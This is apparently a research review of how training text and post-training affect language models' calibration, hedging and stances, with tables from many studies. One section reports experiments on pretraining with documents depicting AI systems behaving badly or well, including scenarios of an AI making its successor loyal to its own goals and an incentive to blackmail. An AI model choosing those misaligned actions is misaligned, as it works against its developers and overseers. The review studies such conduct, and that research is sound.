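A model that learns new facts can also become more accurate while giving correct answers a lower probability. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) continued training three base models on factual statements as a baseline for their own method. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, and the probability it gave to correct answers rose from 12.4% to 20.9%. On a second set, taken from Wikidata, its accuracy rose from 20.7% to 37.4%, but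 the probability it gave to correct answers fell from 4.4% to 2.6%.

The team's way of measuring probability may explain the fall. They had the model list its most probable answers and counted the probability of a correct answer only if it appeared on the list. Facts the model had only weakly learned would newly join the list and lower the average. Even so, learning more facts doesn't guarantee that a model becomes more confident.

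### Nine mixtures at two model sizes

Fan and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to this question, measuring both accuracy and confidence. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures, each combining one of three sources of web text with one of three sets of proportions. The web text came from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or RefinedWeb, which has had little quality filtering. The rest was code and a curated collection that included Wikipedia, scientific papers, books and Stack Exchange answers.

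They tested the models on 20 benchmarks in four categories. For each benchmark they recorded the accuracy and the average probability that the model gave to the option it chose. Their measure of calibration, which they call alignment, is the correlation between these two figures across the benchmarks in a category:

$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})(c_j - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_j (c_j - \bar{c})^2}}$$

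Here $a_j$ is the accuracy on benchmark $j$, $c_j$ is the average confidence on it, and the bars mark averages over the category. A value near 1 means the model is most confident on the benchmarks where it does best.

The table gives the difference that FineWeb-Edu made compared with RefinedWeb, before any post-training:

| Category | Accuracy, 240 million | Accuracy, 1 billion | Alignment, 240 million | Alignment, 1 billion |
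|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.1 points | +2.5 points | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Language inference | +5.0 points | −4.4 points | −0.80 | +0.16 |
| Common sense | −0.9 points | −0.7 points | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Word and sentence meaning | +1.0 points | −1.3 points | +0.13 | −0.06 |

The science results fit the idea that curated text adds knowledge but does little for calibration. Accuracy rose at both model sizes, while alignment, already high, fell slightly. In the larger models, alignment was 0.83 with RefinedWeb and 0.81 with FineWeb-Edu.

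The results were most striking for language inference, the task of judging whether one passage follows from another. In the small models, FineWeb-Edu improved accuracy but lowered alignment from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger models, it lowered accuracy and improved alignment. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't choose training data for large models from small-scale tests alone. That advice seems sound, but these results are weak evidence that educational text damages calibration.

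### What the alignment figure leaves out

Alignment compares averages for whole benchmarks, so it can't show whether confidence is at the right level. Consider two more invented models, each tested on four benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy on the four benchmarks | Average confidence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% | 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% | 1 |
| B | 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% | 63%, 62%, 61%, 60% | −1 |

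Model A has perfect alignment, but its confidence is 25 to 40 points too high on every benchmark. Model B is far better calibrated by the usual standard, with confidence always within three points of its accuracy, even though it has the worst possible alignment.

Fan and colleagues interpret low or negative alignment as a sign that models are overconfident when they are wrong. The measure can't show this, because each $c_j$ averages confidence over both right and wrong answers. A model could have much lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones and still have negative alignment. Testing the interpretation would require comparing confidence with correctness question by question, as the expected calibration error and the Brier score do.

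The language-inference figures are also uncertain because the category has only four benchmarks, one of which has just 56 questions. A correlation of 0.68 across four points has a 95% interval from −0.81 to 0.99, using the margin-of-error formula applied earlier to political stances. This interval exaggerates the uncertainty about the comparison, since both groups of models took the same tests, but four points still provide little evidence.

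The measure also varies a lot with other parts of the training mixture. In the 1-billion-parameter models, alignment on language inference was −0.32 in mixtures with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and 0.26 with 45%. The 0.90 difference between the last two is larger than the drop Fan and colleagues attribute to educational filtering in the small models.

These models could also barely do the task. After instruction finetuning, the larger ones averaged between 43% and 44% on the language-inference benchmarks. Two of the four benchmarks offer two options and two offer three, so random guessing would average about 42%. When a model is close to guessing, its accuracy depends largely on which label it chooses most often, and training on a different corpus can easily change that.

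Another complication is that the RefinedWeb mixtures and the FineWeb-Edu mixtures took their code from different collections. The DCLM mixtures used the same code as FineWeb-Edu, which makes them a cleaner comparison:

| Alignment before post-training | RefinedWeb | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, 240 million | 0.68 | 0.54 | −0.12 |
| Language inference, 1 billion | −0.26 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
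| Science, 240 million | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Science, 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In the small models, FineWeb-Edu still does much worse than DCLM on language inference, so the source of the code can't explain most of that drop. In the larger models, FineWeb-Edu is now slightly behind DCLM instead of ahead. On science alignment, the two are almost level at both sizes. If these datasets resemble what the same two filters selected in Wettig's corpus, DCLM contains roughly twice as much text from blogs, comments and reviews as FineWeb-Edu, but that difference had no clear effect on science alignment.

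The mixtures also varied the share of curated reference material, from 10% to 20% to 30%. Alignment on science was 0.83, 0.81 and 0.81 in the larger models and 0.79, 0.72 and 0.79 in the smaller ones, with no trend in either. But the share of code rose with the curated text, from 25% to 45%, so an effect of one could have hidden an effect of the other. The curated material also includes Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum, so it isn't purely encyclopedic.

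All 20 benchmarks have answer keys, and none was designed to compare settled questions with contested ones. The confidence differences between mixtures partly persisted after later finetuning, but that doesn't make the alignment figure a better measure of those differences.

### Web text and popular misconceptions

The effect of curation should be easier to see on questions that many documents get wrong than on school science questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The popular answer is that you will get arthritis, but there is no good evidence for this.

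Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, looked for features that predict such scores across 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Many developers don't publish their data mixtures, so the team estimated them from text the models generated. Each model wrote 5,000 to 10,000 texts, prompted only with a start-of-document marker, and another model classified them as web, code, books, reference or academic text. For models with known training data, the share of web-like output correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in the corpus.

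Models that produced more web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if misconceptions are more common on the open web than in books and reference works. But including this feature can't have improved predictions of the scores by much. Guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of 3.7 percentage points. Using only the model's size and the amount of training text reduced the error to 2.8 points, and adding the best features of architecture and data, including web-like output, reduced it to 2.3.

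The link also doesn't show that web text caused the lower scores. The 92 models date from 2019 to 2024 and differ in many ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that trends in data and architecture changed over the period, so a high share of web text might partly reflect a model's generation.

They therefore trained their own 460-million-parameter models on mixtures of Dolma, an open corpus, with different shares of web text. Each model was trained on 10 billion tokens. As predicted, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the share of web text grew. Differences in accuracy might not be significant in such small models, so they also used a margin-based loss. With that loss, the model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than the one trained on 30%, which was the only exception to the trend.

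The exception may be noise, but it matters because accuracy measures only which answer a model prefers, whereas a margin presumably depends on how strongly the model prefers it. The evidence that less web text leads to more truthful choices is therefore a little firmer than any evidence that it leads to better-founded confidence.

Web text is also a broad category. By Wettig's count, about a third of it is blogs, comments and reviews, and much of the rest is product pages, lists, news and company announcements. A model could learn misconceptions from badly researched health articles written in a neutral voice as easily as from forum arguments. To separate these two sources, researchers could repeat the runs with the total share of web text fixed and only the mix of formats changed.

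### Removing Reddit, code or instructions

A small test in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) compared models trained with and without one recognisable source of conversation and opinion. The researchers asked people and models to judge whether the writers of 1,198 Reddit posts about mental health showed distress that was "none", "mild" or "moderate or more". To find out whether pretraining affected the answers, they tested five 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a suite that the Allen Institute for AI trained on different versions of its data. One model was trained on the full Dolma corpus, and each of the others was trained on a version that lacked one kind of text.

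| Training text | "None" | "Mild" | "Moderate or more" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 39.3% | 50.6% | 9.9% | 0.316 |
| Without Reddit | 1.2% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.187 |
| Without code | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.145 |
| Without mathematics and code | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.125 |
| Without instruction data | 14.4% | 84.3% | 0.2% | 0.262 |

Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the posts that belong under each label and wrongly includes fewer others, with all three labels counting equally. People from the same community as each post's author supplied the reference labels. They put 23.0% of the posts under "none", 37.3% under "mild" and 39.7% under the most severe label.

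Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the pretraining mixture affects how a model represents and calibrates the severity scale. The models did use the scale differently. But the researchers use "calibration" to mean agreement with people's ratings of distress, which is separate from whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

The scores also suggest that the models without Reddit or code weren't using the scale. A program that answered "mild" to every post would have a macro F1 of about 0.18, almost the same as the model without Reddit. Always answering "none" would score about 0.125, the same as the model without mathematics and code. Even the full model did no better than random labels, which would score about 0.33.

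Removing a source therefore changed the answer that a model fell back on when it couldn't do the task. This effect of the training text could mislead anyone who took a firm, repeated "mild" for a considered judgment. But it is weak evidence about Reddit as a source of opinion, because removing code, which contains almost no opinion, had an effect at least as strong. The posts also came from Reddit, so the model trained without Reddit had less practice with the kind of writing it had to judge.

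### Varying the ratio itself

None of these experiments varied the ratio of argumentative text to reference text and then measured confidence separately on settled and contested questions. No published study appears to have done so, although the literature is large and one could have been missed.

| Study | What changed in the training text | What the researchers measured | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
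| Wettig and colleagues | Shares of formats and topics | Accuracy, fit to web text | None |
| Roberts and colleagues | Share of knowledge-rich text | Loss on right answers | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Web source and proportions | Accuracy, average confidence | None |
| Liu, Bertsch and colleagues | Share of web text | Accuracy, margin-based loss | None |
| Aquilina and colleagues | One source removed | Choice of severity label | Disputed judgments, but no measure of confidence |

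Researchers already have the tools for a first test. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent in web text, so it is practical to vary one while holding the other steady. A researcher could keep every topic at its usual share and build three corpora: one with the ordinary balance of formats, one with more blogs and comment sections, and one with more knowledge articles. Wettig's team needed 183 hours on an H100, a common type of AI chip, to train each of their larger models. Training three models of this size on each corpus, to measure how much results vary by chance, would take about 1,650 hours, which a university laboratory could manage.

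Corpora that cover the same topics can still make different claims, so the researcher would also have to count how many documents in each corpus support each answer, at least for the test questions. Alternatively, the researcher could rewrite the same claims in both genres, but this would replace real documents with synthetic ones.

The settled questions would have to be simple ones that the models can answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Models of this size score between 30% and 34% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so on hard questions their confidence would mostly reflect ignorance. The researcher could compute the Brier score on the settled questions. For contested questions, the researcher could include "disputed" as an option and compare the models' answers with a survey of experts.

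## Does later training undo what the corpus set?

Most of the experiments on curated text tested base models, which few people use. If later training undoes what the corpus set, the corpus's effects on confidence may never reach the people who use assistants. Post-training could also have mixed effects, such as changing how an assistant words its answers but not which answers it gives.

### Wording, stance and probability

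If the example responses in instruction tuning rarely hedge, the model learns to hedge rarely. Preference training raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other, so it can change anything that tends to differ between the two, such as tone, firmness or which side the response takes.

Later training can change how a model words its claims without changing the claims themselves. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples a model's answers repeatedly to estimate its confidence, adds a matching hedge, and trains the model on the hedged answers. The aim is for the model to make each claim as often as before, but add a hedge such as "probably" when its sampled answers disagree.

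Probabilities can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the results for MMLU, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE of answer probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
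|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

In all nine combinations of model and question set, tuning made the answer probabilities less well calibrated, but it made the stated confidence better calibrated in six. On easy science questions, Llama's accuracy was 82.2% both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The base model had stated far too little confidence, so the increase made its stated confidence much more accurate. But base models have had no training in rating their own answers, so their stated confidence is a weak baseline.

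Political stance seems to change less. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports that the correlation between models' stances and their training text was already present in most base models and persisted through Olmo 3's post-training. But Olmo 3's post-training data lean even further left than its pretraining data, so post-training was unlikely to reverse the model's leaning. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), the study of 32 Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between a model's leanings and its post-training data. This is also weak evidence, because one of the two post-training datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10.

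### Pretraining on text about AI conduct

The best evidence that an effect of pretraining text can outlast post-training comes from Tice and colleagues, who varied the text about AI systems in the training data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of selected data. The first model got the ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. This removed 9.3% of the web documents, which they replaced by repeating others. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

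To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with more than 2,700 aligned and more than 2,700 misaligned documents for each. The other 1,503 were based on a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

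| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary web text about AI evidently made the models choose badly more often, since removing it helped on both sets. Adding good examples helped much more. The extra bad examples had a small effect, which did not extend to the held-out scenarios.

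All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training, although the prompts differed between the two measurements.

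Before post-training, the model trained on the bad examples made more misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, but afterward it made fewer. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. The claim that pretraining effects survive in weaker form therefore holds only for the good examples.

Some features of the design made the effects of pretraining more likely to survive post-training. Post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios. Cost limited the team to one training run per condition, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

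The experiment tested how a model acts when told that it is an AI assistant, not what it believes about the world. Post-training directly shapes an assistant's conduct but includes few examples about the causes of global warming or the Bronze Age collapse, so a factual stance might be even more likely to survive it. Confidence is different because post-training can change it across all subjects at once, but the experiment did not measure confidence.

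### A larger model and more distant tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on the good examples and another on the bad, using about 340 million tokens for each, and left a third copy without this training. They then gave all three instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

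On the original scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier study and all three copies did much better overall. The differences were smaller still on the textbook scenarios. The copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of the seven chat-based tests. The copy trained on good examples did better in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

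With either set of documents, the model behaved at least as well in chat as it did without them. OpenAI suggests that, in chat, reading about the subject may matter more than how the AI in the documents behaves. The equivalent in a factual dispute would be a model that became more careful about vaccines after reading a lot about them, whichever side the documents took.

OpenAI used far fewer documents and added them only after pretraining, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier one, though it limits what the earlier one implies. If researchers change a corpus and then ask an assistant short questions close to that text, they might find a lasting effect that has little influence on ordinary conversations.

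### Base models inside post-training

Post-training can also carry forward the influence of pretraining, because developers usually start from a pretrained language model when they build the reward model that scores an assistant's responses. Christian, Thompson and colleagues used word lists from psychology to examine ten open reward models (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ICLR 2026). Those built on Llama favoured words about "agency" (roughly, a person's own achievement and independence), while those built on Gemma favoured words about "communion" (warmth and ties to others).

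The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models in the same way on identical preference data, and it persisted when they changed the source and amount of that data. It also appeared in the probabilities of the underlying base models. So two developers could collect the same human judgments and still reward somewhat different answers.

Llama and Gemma differ in more than their corpora, so the study doesn't show that particular documents caused the difference. It also concerns values, not firmness. A base model's preference for blunt or cautious prose might pass into a reward model in the same way, and the corpus could then influence an assistant's manner even where post-training seems to set it. Christian and colleagues did not test this.

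### What each stage adds

Because the Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3 at every stage, researchers can see when a habit appears. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, did this with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They made each request 30 times and then posed the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their score for how deep a preference goes is

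$$\pi = D \times F$$

where $D$ is the share of direct requests that get the most common answer, and $F$ is the share of situations in which that answer returns. They call a preference deep if $D$ is above 0.65 and $\pi$ above 0.40, and shallow if only $D$ passes its threshold. The instruction-tuned model chose the monarch in every direct request and in 93% of the situations, which makes that preference deep. When asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73% of direct requests but in only 13% of situations, so $\pi$ was about 0.09.

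| Olmo-3-7B after | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Preference training and reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Repeated samples mostly agreed on 17.8% of requests for the base model and 51.5% for the assistant, although these questions have no right answer. Part of the increase may come from the format, since the base model answered in a plain question-and-answer layout. Even so, a researcher who used this agreement to measure confidence would find the assistant much more confident than its base model, even though it had learned nothing that justified the increase.

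Deep preferences grew much less, which suggests that pretraining set many of them. The instruction-tuned model's most common answer matched the base model's for 62.3% of the deepest preferences and 20.7% of the shallowest. Instruction tuning therefore replaced some deep preferences too.

Whether a training stage changes a habit may depend on what its data compare. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked how strongly models favoured a harmless option. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference stayed flat through instruction tuning and rose sharply at preference training. In Olmo 3 32B Think, which went through the same stages, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. The Instruct model's preference pairs ranked chat responses, whereas the Think model's contrasted stronger and weaker reasoning. By the same logic, preference data would affect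 hedging mainly when the preferred and rejected responses tend to differ in how much they hedge.

### Calibration after instruction tuning

The assistants that Proskurina and colleagues tested had been through their developers' own post-training, so the comparison can't isolate instruction tuning. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, did the tuning themselves. They trained three base models on sets of example responses, with no preference training, and tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages. The table gives the ECE on GlobalMMLU, a four-option exam, as a fraction:

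| Model | Base | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu 3 | OpenHermes with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.032 |

Tuning without label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points, but confidence rose by more. In Yoruba, which did not appear in the tuning data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

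On a harder exam with up to ten options, however, tuning slightly improved Mistral's calibration, from 0.150 to about 0.13. Mistral's small changes also fit the earlier finding that a model in the same family stayed fairly well calibrated through instruction tuning but lost calibration in preference training.

The right-hand column shows that a change to the training procedure can prevent most of the damage. In ordinary training, the target gives the token that came next a probability of 1. Label smoothing moves a small share $\beta$ of that to all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary equally:

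$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}(k=y) + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

$t_k$ is the target for token $k$, $y$ is the token that came next, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for that token and 0 for the others. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, giving any token a probability much above 90% does not reduce the loss. Accuracy on GlobalMMLU hardly changed, so much of the overconfidence came from how the models learned from the examples rather than from their factual knowledge.

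These figures also allow a rough comparison between the effects of corpus and post-training. Different developers trained the three base models on different corpora, yet the models' calibration errors are within 0.03 of one another. Tuning raised Gemma's error by 0.13 with one set of examples and 0.27 with the other. So on exam questions, post-training can easily outweigh the differences between these developers' corpora. Fan and colleagues found that the confidence differences between their mixtures carried over less at 1 billion parameters than at 240 million, which is consistent with this. However, documents about exam questions seldom conflict, which makes these questions an easy case for the view that later training can undo what the corpus set.

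### Hedging in current assistants

People who use an assistant mostly see its wording. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Google DeepMind, includes an audit that looks for controversial claims stated without a hedge. One model proposes a rule about the model being audited, such as that it doesn't hedge about a certain area of nutrition, and writes questions to test the rule. A program then checks the answers for hedging words. Example questions in the instructions include whether seed oils cause inflammation and what mainly caused the Bronze Age collapse.

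A rule counts as a discovery if significantly more than 33% of the answers contain no hedging words. The threshold assumes that a well-calibrated model would hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time. The method also limits the expected share of false discoveries. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, runs of 600 questions produced an average of 12.0 rules, of which 11.7 held up when each was tested on 100 new questions. Asking the model to describe its own habits produced 7.5 rules per run, of which fewer than one held up.

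GPT-4o-mini evidently often answers contested questions without a hedge in many areas. Madras and colleagues don't report how it handles settled claims, so it's unclear whether it hedges less than it should on contested questions in particular or rarely hedges about anything. Counting words can also miss a sentence like "Historians disagree about the cause", which describes the dispute correctly but may contain no word on the list. The scale in *Clash of Languages* (2026) would treat that sentence differently, because it counts opposing arguments as hedging.

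In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on the settled science of climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The assistants almost never presented the scientific consensus as one view among several, even when a user expressed strong doubt. On climate, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was sceptical, while Qwen softened its tone and Mistral hardly changed.

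However, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly under the same pressure, and it asserted the basic facts about climate less firmly over five turns of growing scepticism. Cheon left questions of value out of the main results, so this study doesn't compare contested questions with settled ones.

Other audits measure how well hedging distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but hedging was only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

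In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 150 by people. The models' essays had twice the density of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, meaning remarks on a matter's complexity that don't tie the doubt to any evidence. But the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have produced some of those remarks.

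These audits show that assistants can be firm about settled science and blunt about some contested questions, but the evidence comes from different models and measures. None of the audits tested the same assistants on matched settled and contested claims.

### The missing base model

Even a matched audit could not show where an assistant's manner came from. Suppose a researcher finds that an assistant hedges on 5% of settled questions and 25% of contested ones. With invented figures, here are two base models that could lie behind it:

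| | Settled questions hedged | Contested questions hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 5% | 25% |
| Possible base model A | 5% | 25% |
| Possible base model B | 30% | 50% |

If the base model was A, the assistant's bluntness was there before post-training. If it was B, post-training removed hedges from answers to both kinds of question and kept the 20-point difference that the base model had learned. The assistant's answers are the same in both cases, but a developer who wanted more hedging would look to the corpus if the base model was A and to the preference data if it was B.

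Some habits plainly come from the developer. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash gave one of three nearly identical stock replies to 36 of its questions, mostly declining to discuss politics. Habits that vary more are harder to trace. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes and found that Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words as a base model and none as an assistant, while an OpenAI assistant used 14.03. The paper concludes that Meta's post-training suppressed the habit and OpenAI's amplified it. However, it compares base and assistant versions only for Llama, and that comparison rests on four dashes. Without data from the OpenAI assistant's base model, we can't tell whether its rate reflects the corpus, post-training or both.

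Hedging is also hard to compare, because a base model's wording depends on the genre the prompt suggests. A fair comparison would put each question to the base model in several settings, such as a reference article, a forum thread and a list of questions and answers. The three assistants in Cheon's study have public base models, so researchers could run this comparison on them. OpenAI has not released the base model behind GPT-4o-mini, so outsiders can't tell whether its unhedged answers began in pretraining.
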